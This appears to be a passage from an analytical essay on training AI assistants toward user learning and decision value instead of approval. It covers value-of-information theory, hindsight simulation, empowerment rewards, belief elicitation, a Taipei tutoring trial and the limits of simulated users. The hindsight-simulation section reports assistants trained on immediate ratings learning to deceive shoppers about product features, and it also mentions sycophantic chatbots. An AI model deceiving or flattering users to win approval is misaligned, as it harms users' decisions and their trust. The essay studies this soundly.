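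A reader can end up believing the right answer without being able to solve the next problem. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* addresses this with explanations of mathematics and programming problems. Its teacher model receives both the problem and the solution, and has to write only the reasoning that connects them. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the first part of the reward depends on the probability $s_k$ that it gives to each token of the solution:

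$$r_{\text{solution}} = \operatorname{average}_k(\ln s_k) + \alpha\,\min_k(\ln s_k)$$

The minimum is there because an average can hide a gap in understanding. If the student gives nine tokens a probability of 0.99 and one crucial token 0.01, the average log probability is –0.47, but the minimum is –4.6.

The second part deters the teacher from just stating the solution. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's next-token probabilities, based on the solution, with the student's, based only on the problem and the explanation so far. The reward subtracts the average KL divergence between the two across all tokens, plus a multiple of the largest, so a single confusing step can greatly reduce the reward.

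Both the teacher and the student that scored it had 7 billion parameters. After training, the teacher wrote explanations for about 17,000 problems, and the researchers trained new students on those explanations. They trained comparison students on edited reasoning about the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Averaged over three tests of mathematics and science, students with 7 billion parameters scored 49.5% with the small teacher's explanations and 46.6% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, up from 39.2% before training on either. Students with 32 billion parameters scored 73.2% and 71.5%, respectively. The small teacher's advantage is modest, and part of it comes from a mathematics exam with only 30 problems, but the teacher was about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

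Another experiment tested the reward itself. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of each problem, and the researchers ranked them by reward. They trained one student on the top-ranked explanations, another on the second-ranked ones, and so on. The correlation between rank and the students' later test performance was above 0.89. The reward, an immediate measure of belief, therefore predicted performance on new problems, whereas the end-of-course exams at the Air Force Academy largely did not.

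However, the method would be hard to use with people. A person reads one explanation, while these student models trained on thousands, and nobody can measure the probability a person assigns to each word of a solution. *RoDeL* (2026) tests something a little closer to lasting learning. It stores the teacher's answers about a document in a small set of extra parameters that serves as the student's memory, then rewards the teacher for how well the student answers questions.

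### The choice of reader

Researchers have used this kind of reward for several other tasks. *Less Is More* (2025) trains a model to condense documents and rewards it when a second, frozen model answers questions correctly from the summary. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) has one model write notes during a game and scores them by how probable a second model finds the right later moves after reading them. Developers can train these systems with the actual reader, which is a model in use as well as in training. An assistant's developer has to train with a substitute because the assistant's reader is a person.

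The choice of model to stand in for the user can change the result. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors from the same starting model, rewarding each tutor for the quality of the move a simulated student made after reading its advice. Competitive players gave higher ratings to advice from the tutor whose simulated student was a model trained to imitate students than to advice from the tutor whose simulated student was GPT-5.4. These ratings don't show whether the advice improved anyone's chess.

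In another line of work, the reader predicts the model's own behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well a reader can use it to predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) scores a model's written reasoning the same way. Neither method needs an answer key, because the developer can run the model and see what it does.

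When a model is trained on its reader's forecasts, the reward still depends on who the reader is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five reader models of different strengths to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weak readers predict the behavior but made strong readers worse at it, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The strong readers had probably inferred more from the original conversation, so a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more. A reward based only on the weak readers' predictions would have favored these explanations.

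## When information is worth having

In all of these experiments, someone chose the reader's question before the model wrote anything, and the reward measured how well the reader could then answer it. Real users have their own purposes, and the fifth premise of the case for replacement is that information gain accounts for them. This premise can fail because the information is useless to the user, or because the user wanted something other than information.

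### Bits and consequences

Suppose a user is about to take an antibiotic that is equally likely to have come from either of two factories. An assistant that tells the user which factory made it removes 1 bit of uncertainty but doesn't change what the user does. The user also has a 10% chance of being allergic to the drug, which is only 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

Now suppose that an allergic reaction would cause the user 100 units of harm, and that taking a safe alternative drug would cause 5 because it works a little less well. The first drug has an expected harm of 10, so a user who doesn't know whether they are allergic should take the alternative and accept the harm of 5. A user who knows needs the alternative only 10% of the time, which lowers the expected harm to 0.5. Knowing about the allergy is therefore worth 4.5 units, while knowing about the factory is worth nothing, even though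 it provides twice as many bits of information.

The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is how much better a person's decision is expected to turn out once they have it:

$$\text{value} = \sum_m P(m)\,\max_a E[U(a) \mid m] \;-\; \max_a E[U(a)]$$

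Here $a$ is an option, $U(a)$ is how well it turns out and $m$ is a message the person might receive. In the first term, the person chooses after receiving the message, and in the second they choose without it. Howard objected that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same number of bits.

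The allergy carries 0.47 bits however much the alternative drug costs, but the value of knowing about it changes a great deal:

| Cost of the alternative | Expected cost without knowing | Expected cost with knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the person is torn between the options, and worth nothing when one option is at least as good as the other whatever the information turns out to be.

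The same mismatch occurs with partial evidence. With the alternative valued at 5, the user should switch to the first drug once the risk of allergy drops below 5%. A message that lowers the risk from 10% to 6% removes 0.14 bits of uncertainty but does not change the decision. A second message that lowers it from 6% to 4% changes the decision, although it removes only 0.09 bits.

Accuracy gain doesn't solve this problem, because its average over the possible truths is also 0.47 bits for the allergy and 1 bit for the factory. It rewards only true information, but that includes trivia.

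Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract. The company's costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Measured to the nearest hundredth, the uncertainty is about 6.6 bits for the costs and 7.6 bits for the rival's bid. Yet knowing the rival's bid would raise expected profit by 27/96, and knowing the costs would raise it by 1/96. The rival's bid determines whether the company can win, so knowing it gives the company far more control over the result.

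Knowing both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Bits from independent facts add up, but the value of one fact can depend on knowing another. For example, a dose per kilogram is no use to someone who doesn't know their weight. A developer who rewarded each fact separately would therefore misjudge the value of both.

In principle, the developer could measure information by how much it improves the user's decision instead of in bits. Frankel and Kamenica show that every decision problem has its own matching measures of uncertainty and information, so a reward based on this value would be as coherent as one in bits. But the developer would need to know which decision the user faces and how much each outcome matters to them. Comparing this value across users is also awkward. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in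 a person's expected utility from the most they would pay for the information, and advises against using the first when attitudes to risk are important.

### When free information can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that more information is never a bad thing for a rational person. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of this well-known argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

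The proof is one step. Write $f(a,m)$ for $P(m)\,E[U(a) \mid m]$, the contribution that message $m$ makes to the expected result of option $a$. Then

$$\sum_m \max_a f(a,m) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_m f(a,m)$$

On the left, the person picks the best option for each message, while on the right they pick one option and keep it whatever the message. Someone who can adapt can always stick with the single option, so adapting can't do worse. The value of information is the difference between the two sides, and it is zero when one option is best after every message, as in the factory example.

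In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow state what the theorem assumes. Getting the information must have no drawback the person cares about, including lost time, and must not affect the events the outcome depends on. The person must choose the option with the highest expected utility and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even then, the theorem guarantees a better result only on average, since a reliable source is sometimes wrong.

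An assistant's users often don't meet these conditions. Reading takes time, so a long answer has to be more useful than a short one. Users can also be wrong about how reliable the assistant is. Suppose the user with the possible allergy consults an assistant that always says the first drug is safe, and the user believes the assistant is right 99% of the time. The user switches to the first drug, which raises their expected cost from 5 to 10. They still think the advice was valuable, because they now estimate the drug's expected cost at about 0.1.

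Ahmed and Salow argue that looking at evidence can leave even a careful reasoner worse off. Imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which you can see only to within one position either way. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, or one that pays $1 if it is on an even number. If you don't look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you should refuse both. If you look when the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. This can happen only if you can't tell exactly what evidence you have received. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible, and misplaced trust is a more pressing worry for a developer.

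### Rating the outcome instead of the answer

If the point of information is a better decision, one option is to reward the assistant for how the user's decision turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by delaying the user's rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a choice. A language model then simulates the consequences, and the user rates the assistant only after seeing them.

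The reasoning depends on two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards, $s$ a possible state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ how well the user can expect to do if $s$ is true and they act on $z$. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,EU(s,z) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s w(s)\,EU(s,z)$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world and $w$ is the simulator's. An immediate rating reflects foresight value, which the assistant can raise by changing $b$. A developer can prevent the assistant from changing $w$ by not showing the simulator the conversation. The assistant's words then affect hindsight value only through what the user does.

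A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the televisions on offer has it. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one –1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims that one model has 8K and the shopper is 95% convinced, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 – 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is –1. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which scores 0 in both foresight and hindsight. Training therefore favors the honest answer if it uses hindsight ratings, but the lie if it uses immediate ones.

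Liang and colleagues built three settings of this kind, in which the assistant advised on restaurants, online courses or products in an online marketplace. In each, the user had a requirement and could choose one of three options or none. Only the assistant could see the full table of each option's price and eight features, some of which were unspecified. The team measured true utility as 0 for choosing nothing, –1 for choosing an option that failed the requirement, and, for a suitable option, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

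The assistants were versions of Meta's Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger Llama played both the user and the simulator during training. In all three settings, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell. Training on hindsight ratings raised true utility. The table gives the marketplace results for simulated users, whose ratings run from –1 to 1, and for people, who gave ratings from 1 to 5.

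| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated users: true utility | –0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A true utility of –0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. The hindsight score of 0.18 is better than it looks, because sometimes no option was suitable and 0 was the best possible result.

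For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and used a different Llama model, trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Those who used the hindsight-trained chatbot did much better, but the two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost tied, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer it. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the other.

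Participants were playing a role, though, and lost nothing by buying the wrong television. Buyers found out whether the product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't regret missing a good purchase that the chatbot had talked them out of. A rating scheme that also leaves these users uninformed might train an assistant to be too discouraging.

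Hindsight simulation still rewards approval, but the approval comes after the simulated outcome. Unlike rewarding beliefs, this doesn't require measuring what the user thinks, and it gives high stakes more weight without the developer having to quantify them. The simulator still needs something like an answer key, because it has to know whether the television has 8K. In these experiments, the table supplied that information. When the team replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own small model, simulated users' true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than –0.71.

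The harder cases are those where consequences arrive slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation after $N$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before and $r$ is the reward at a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error after 10 steps can still be about three times the whole range of one step's reward. After 50 steps it is at most 5% of that range. A shopping trip is over in a step or two, but advice about a career or a chronic illness would need a long simulation, and a model would have to get all of it roughly right.

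The two rewards also differ when a user makes a good decision for bad reasons. An assistant could invent a story about a manufacturer's reliability to steer a shopper toward the television that really is best for them. The shopper is pleased with the purchase, so a hindsight rating gives the assistant full reward, while accuracy gain on the question of reliability would be negative. Hindsight simulation also rewards an explanation no more than a bare instruction to buy option B, unless the shopper values the explanation. This is fine for somebody who buys one television in ten years, but not for somebody who will face the same kind of choice every week, possibly without the assistant.

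### Leaving the choices to the user

Another proposal rewards neither beliefs nor outcomes but the user's ability to affect what happens, which researchers call empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They define a programmer's empowerment at a given point as

$$I(\text{next action};\ \text{future text} \mid \text{text so far})$$

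Empowerment is the mutual information between the programmer's next action and the future program, just as the value of an experiment can be measured by the mutual information between its result and an unknown quantity. Empowerment is high when the programmer's next action largely determines how the program turns out, and low when that action is easy to predict.

The quantity is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the entropy of the next action, which a language model can estimate. Ellis and colleagues therefore took finished programs, cut each at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation was. They kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that stretch and stop. With a threshold of 0.8, tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 would all be kept, since their product is 0.92.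 A fourth token at 0.3 would bring the product down to 0.28, so the assistant would stop before it and let the programmer decide.

Nobody rated anything during training. The programs didn't even come from people, since another language model had written them.

In the user study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained version that was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained version's, and they deleted fewer characters from the trained assistant's suggestions after accepting them. The trained assistant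 made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions in total.

This is evidence that people approve of an assistant that stops at the right time, but the study doesn't report whether participants understood their programs better afterwards. All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues leave other kinds of code to future work.

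The method also departs from the theory by using entropy, which is only an upper limit on empowerment. Predictable text must therefore be unimportant, but unpredictable text may be unimportant as well. A programmer's choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name is hard to predict, so the assistant would stop there too, even though the choice has almost no effect on the program.

The lay summary of the 2026 conference paper *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting ones. That division of labor makes sense for an experienced programmer, but a beginner may need to practise the routine code that the assistant has learned to take over. Empowering someone now and teaching them to manage alone can therefore require opposite behavior.

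### Requests that are not for learning

Many users don't want to learn something or make a choice. Somebody who asks for a script to rename 400 photographs wants the photographs renamed, and somebody who asks for a letter to a landlord wants their deposit back. If the script works and the letter is persuasive, the assistant has done its job, even if the user's information gain about programming or tenancy law is close to zero. An assistant rewarded for that information gain would get a higher reward for explaining loops or the history of deposit schemes.

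A small amount of information still matters in these requests. If the script overwrites the original files, the user should know before running it. If the deadline for claiming the deposit is Friday, that fact is worth more than the rest of the letter. Both facts meet Howard's test because the user would act differently on learning them.

Cases where a user needs comfort are harder. Suppose a user's dog has died and they ask whether they should have noticed the illness sooner. If the honest answer is "probably", the assistant would be rewarded for saying so, because it makes the user's beliefs more accurate, and would earn nothing for a few kind words. But the knowledge hurts, and it can't improve any decision except perhaps one about a future pet.

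Other people would rather not know. They may want to watch a film without knowing the ending in advance, or to live without the result of a test for an inherited disease that has no treatment. This preference isn't irrational, and it doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies only when learning the information has no downside in itself. For these people, it does. The test result might also help them plan, but whether that outweighs their wish not to know is for them to decide.

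One argument for teaching anyway is that people can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. The user with the antibiotic may want only a reminder of the dose. No one can list in advance all the decisions that a piece of knowledge might improve. Lindley meant his measure for that situation, so bits are a reasonable way to value information when its future uses are unknown. People are also poor judges of what teaches them, as the Harvard physics classes showed, so an assistant that always hands over finished work could leave its users less capable without their noticing or complaining.

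However, users usually know far more than the assistant about how they want to spend the next ten minutes. Learning one thing takes time away from something else, and it can be sensible to delegate a tax return to make time to learn the cello. A developer who decides that users ought to learn must also decide what they should learn, even though they never agreed to be taught. The developer could justify teaching almost any subject to almost any user on the grounds that it might be useful later.

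OpenAI's current policy mostly favors the user's wishes. Its public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described the document's core as a chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, and people's instructions are normally the best guide to what they value. This would make an unrequested programming lesson hard to justify.

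But "normally" allows exceptions such as the allergy warning, since hardly anyone who asks about a dose would want the assistant to keep quiet about a likely reaction. In the March article, OpenAI also described a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Benefit is a broader target than approval or learning, and it is harder to measure.

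The fifth premise therefore doesn't hold for all requests. A developer can defend the narrower claim that an assistant should do what the user asked, and add a fact when it would improve the user's decision enough to justify reading it. One sentence about the allergy easily meets that standard, but a page on how the immune system works doesn't unless the user is curious, in which case they can ask for it.

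Accuracy gain might still be useful outside factual questions, as a penalty. The grieving owner doesn't need to be told whether anyone could have spotted the illness, but an assistant that insists nobody could have, when a vet could have, leaves them with a false belief. Accuracy gain is negative in that case and zero for sympathy that makes no claim. A developer could apply the penalty to every request and give the reward only where the user wants to learn. The penalty would apply to false comfort and invented product features, but not to poems or letters unless they misled the person who asked for them.

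## Estimating what a user believes

Both the reward and the penalty depend on what the user believes, which a developer can't observe. The third premise of the case for replacement is that a developer can estimate these beliefs accurately enough to train on the estimates. The developer could ask users for probabilities, give them tests, infer their beliefs from what they do, or have a language model play the user.

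### Asking for probabilities

A developer could simply ask the user how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that two medicines interact. A careless answer costs the user nothing, so experimenters often pay people according to a proper scoring rule. Under one version of the Brier score, a user who reports a probability $r$ receives $1-(1-r)^2$ dollars if the medicines interact and $1-r^2$ dollars if they don't. If the user really believes the probability is $p$, their expected payment is

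$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)(1-r^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

The user's stated probability affects only the last term, so users can expect to earn the most by stating what they actually believe. A user who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 75 cents for claiming to be 90% sure.

Four cents is a weak incentive, though. Someone who dislikes risk may also prefer to report 50%, which always pays 75 cents, over an honest 70%, which pays either 91 cents or 51. Experimenters can remove this reason for caution by letting the score set the user's chance of winning a fixed prize, but that is harder to explain. Experimenters also have to pay for each report separately, because users who earned money for improving their score could earn more by starting with a report they knew was wrong.

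Asking users what they believe also interrupts them. With one question before and one after each reply, a conversation with ten replies would contain 20 interruptions. A developer could instead question a small random sample of users, once each. To compare two answers to the same question, the developer could randomly give each user one of them and then ask what the user believes. Because the answers are assigned randomly, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, so the difference between their final scores estimates which answer taught more. This works for comparing two versions of an assistant across thousands of users, but it gives a very noisy reward for a single answer because individual users start with such different beliefs.

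Some users will refuse to answer, and they may be the ones whose beliefs changed most. In the number-puzzle experiment with sycophantic chatbots, the group whose confidence fell most was far more likely to leave without giving a final rating than the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Asking the question can also change the belief. A user who had never thought about interactions learns from the question that they are possible, and having to give a number may prompt them to think harder or look up the answer. A developer can estimate this effect by questioning some users both before and after the reply and others only after it, then comparing their final answers. It is harder to tell whether a user had a probability in mind, because "50%" may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the user has no idea.

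### Testing before and after

Most people find it easier to choose an answer than to state a probability, but a choice shows only which answer they favor. A user who goes from 55% to 95% sure of the correct answer has gained 0.79 bits of accuracy, but picks the same option both times, so a multiple-choice test records no learning. If a user goes from 49% to 51% sure on a two-option question, the test records a change from wrong to right, although the gain is only 0.06 bits.

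Guessing also inflates the results. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), 1,198 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7% on reading-comprehension questions, most of them multiple-choice or true-or-false. Random guessing would have scored 37.8%. If each pupil either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew only about half the answers. That is a rough estimate, since pupils can often rule out an option or two. The options can also remind a user of something they couldn't have produced unaided, and the options leave out any misconception the test writer didn't think of.

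Answers in a user's own words can reveal unexpected misconceptions, but somebody has to interpret them. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had experienced teachers and tutors judge students' replies from online mathematics lessons. They measured agreement on a small shared set of replies using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.72 for whether a reply was correct and 0.62 for whether two wrong replies contained the same error. A language model agreed with the human judges about correctness as well as they agreed with each other, so marking need not be expensive.

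The larger difficulty is how little people write. Messages from the real students in these lessons averaged about four words. A student who types "12" may be certain or guessing, and a user who doesn't mention a side effect may still know about it.

Users who take a test beforehand also learn from it what to look for in the reply. Asking a different but equally hard question afterwards prevents them from just remembering their first answer, but they still know which topic matters.

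### Inferring knowledge from practice

A tutoring system can avoid extra tests by using ordinary practice as evidence. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it has four parameters:

- the probability that the student knows the skill at the start;
- the probability of learning it from one practice problem;
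- the probability of a slip, which is a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill;
- the probability of a correct guess by a student who doesn't.

Suppose these are 40%, 15%, 10% and 20%, and the student answers the first problem correctly. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they already knew the skill:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

The student may also have learned the skill from the problem, which raises the estimate to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.15 \approx 0.79$. If the answer had been wrong, the same two steps would have lowered the estimate to 0.22.

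The 79% is the system's estimate about the student and doesn't show what the student believes. The method treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't distinguish a student who has no idea from one who is certain of a misconception, and accuracy gain depends on that distinction. The method also reduces a student's progress to two states, and its estimates are only as accurate as the four parameters.

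### The Taipei trial

A tutoring system can get much more evidence from the way a student works. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python course for high school students in Taipei that used this evidence to choose practice problems. Standard knowledge tracing would have worked badly there because students could submit a program as often as they liked and had to solve each problem before moving on. First submissions rarely worked, often because of a minor typing error, and everyone who continued eventually submitted a correct program.

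The researchers instead used a continuous knowledge state, the number of serious attempts $E$ that a student would be expected to need on a standard problem. It starts at $c_1 + c_2$ and falls toward $c_2$ as the student practises:

$$E_{t+1} = c_2 + (E_t - c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a_t)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the student's learning speed and $a_t$ is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more and that students never forget.

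After each problem, a language model read the successive versions of the student's code and counted the meaningful attempts, ignoring changes to spacing or spelling. This count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, while the raw number of submissions explained 8%. The system assumed that the count followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of $0.9\,(1 + a_t)\,E_{t+1}$.

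Nobody knew any student's $c_1$, $c_2$ or $\tau$, so the system estimated them with a particle filter. It kept a list of possible students, called particles, derived from earlier students' records. Each particle had a probability, which rose if that particle had predicted the latest count better than the others. A simplified example has two particles, both with $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 1$. One is a slow learner with $\tau = 0.1$, and the other is a fast learner with $\tau = 0.5$. The real student solves a medium problem in three meaningful attempts.

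| | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Average attempts predicted | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Predicted chance of exactly three attempts | 8% | 21% |
| Probability after the problem | 28% | 72% |

To choose the next problem, the system simulated the next ten problems 50 times for each of the four difficulty levels and picked the level with the best average reward. The reward was based on how well the difficulty matched the learner's estimated skill, not on measured learning, and the researchers set the thresholds for a match by hand. A perfect match earned 1, and each level of mismatch reduced the reward by 0.25. In the example, the slow learner should now get an easy problem and the fast one a hard problem.

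Conversations with the course's chatbot helped set the starting probabilities. To predict whether a student would learn quickly or slowly, another model used records from earlier work, including a language model's rating of how productively the student had used the chatbot. Chung and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fast learner above a random slow one, which would be 50% for guessing. Adding the features that language models had extracted from chats and code raised the AUC from 63.7% to 72.4%. This test used only 102 cases from a small pilot study, and correct classifications rose only from 71 to 73.

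The trial involved 1,047 students at ten schools. For five months, they all had the same lectures and the same chatbot. The software chose problems adaptively for a randomly selected half, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. At the end, the students took a written exam without digital devices. The main analysis covered 770 students, after excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't comparable with the rest. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

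The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate this with as much as six to nine months of schooling, but the conversion depends on estimates of annual progress that vary a lot between countries and subjects. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing.

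Both groups completed about the same number of problems. The adaptive group spent more time on them, made more attempts and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of the gain. But the researchers hadn't assigned engagement at random, so something else could explain both the engagement and the higher scores.

This is good evidence that an estimate of what students know can be useful without being very precise. A mistaken estimate leads to one badly chosen problem, and the student's work on that problem helps correct it. But the system only chose problems and did not train the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that such estimates could serve as a reward for writing explanations.

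The trial also doesn't show how much the richer estimate contributed, because no group used a simpler adaptive system. In the researchers' simulations, removing the language-model features from the starting prediction lowered the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935. Replacing the whole system with a version of two-state knowledge tracing lowered it to 0.673. However, the researchers assumed in these simulations that their formula for learning was correct, which favored their system.

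### Having a model play the user

A simulated user can answer any number of questions without getting tired. Band and colleagues relied on this with their surrogate readers, and so does the training of the tutor EDUARDO, which uses a frozen student. Simulated users are also cheaper than people. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulated user and $5.33 with a person.

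Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. They had simulated users do the same tasks and compared the resulting ratings of the assistants with people's ratings. When the simulator had only basic information about the task and user, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the user, although the profile came from the same conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce.

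In mathematics, the best profile described only how the student interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. Adding what the student understood did not improve the match. A simulator can evidently predict approval quite well without tracking knowledge, so a high correlation with ratings is weak evidence that it could measure beliefs. People also varied a lot, and in 12 of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one got the right answer.

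Other tests found that simulated users make an assistant's job too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more details and complained less. When the researchers told one simulator about these differences and asked it to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

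The errors also differ between groups of people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an assistant had succeeded with a simulated user. For tasks with the same simulated success rate, the assistant's success rate with real US users differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because if the assistant failed a task five times partly through bad luck, the task will look easier with any new user. But that would affect all participants, and the average error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). If simulated beliefs have similar errors, the reward would be less accurate for some users than for others.

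The most serious problem for measuring learning is that simulated students have too much knowledge. Balog and Bakken told six models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who might make mistakes. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5% on questions where pupils averaged 68.7%, and the strongest model was the least realistic. Limiting one simulator to four facts from each text brought its average within about 3 points of the pupils' average. But the correlation between question difficulty for that simulator and for pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. A simulator can therefore match pupils' average score and still be a poor guide to which explanations children need.

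Scarlatos and colleagues found the same weakness in tutoring conversations. When a real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 playing that student made the same error about 2% of the time. Small models trained on real lessons did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 had a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, it reproduced only 19% of the errors.

These results show that simulated students know too much. They don't directly show that the students learn too fast, but the two problems are hard to separate. A model that is pretending not to know something can stop pretending after any explanation, and the tutor then gets credit for teaching it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that an unrealistic learning speed can distort both what a tutor learns to do and its scores.

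The usual tests may not detect this. The chess simulators in *StudentSim* chose the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. After reading advice, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. The researchers counted every switch as a success, so a simulator that understood all advice instantly would have received a perfect score. But a language model had written the advice for the study, so nobody knows how often the real players would have followed it.

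Better descriptions of users make simulators somewhat more realistic. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model to describe a user from one conversation. During training, a simulator acted out each description, and a judge explained where its behavior differed from the real user's. The model then learned to write the corrected description. On 700 new conversations, the average likeness score rose from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10, while descriptions by the much larger GPT-5.5 scored 3.90. Even the best result is far from a faithful copy. The score also measures behavior, such as how users phrase requests and react to replies, so a simulator could score well and still misrepresent what the user believes.

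### The privacy cost

A description that makes a user easier to simulate can also make them easier to identify. Mehri and colleagues tested this with 147 people who had each had at least two conversations. They gave GPT-5.4 mini one conversation and asked it to pick another by the same person from four candidates. It succeeded 44% of the time with full conversations and 51% with only the trained model's descriptions of behavior, compared with 25% for guessing. The improvement amounts to ten people, so it may be partly luck. Both results show that removing names from the conversations or descriptions doesn't make them anonymous.

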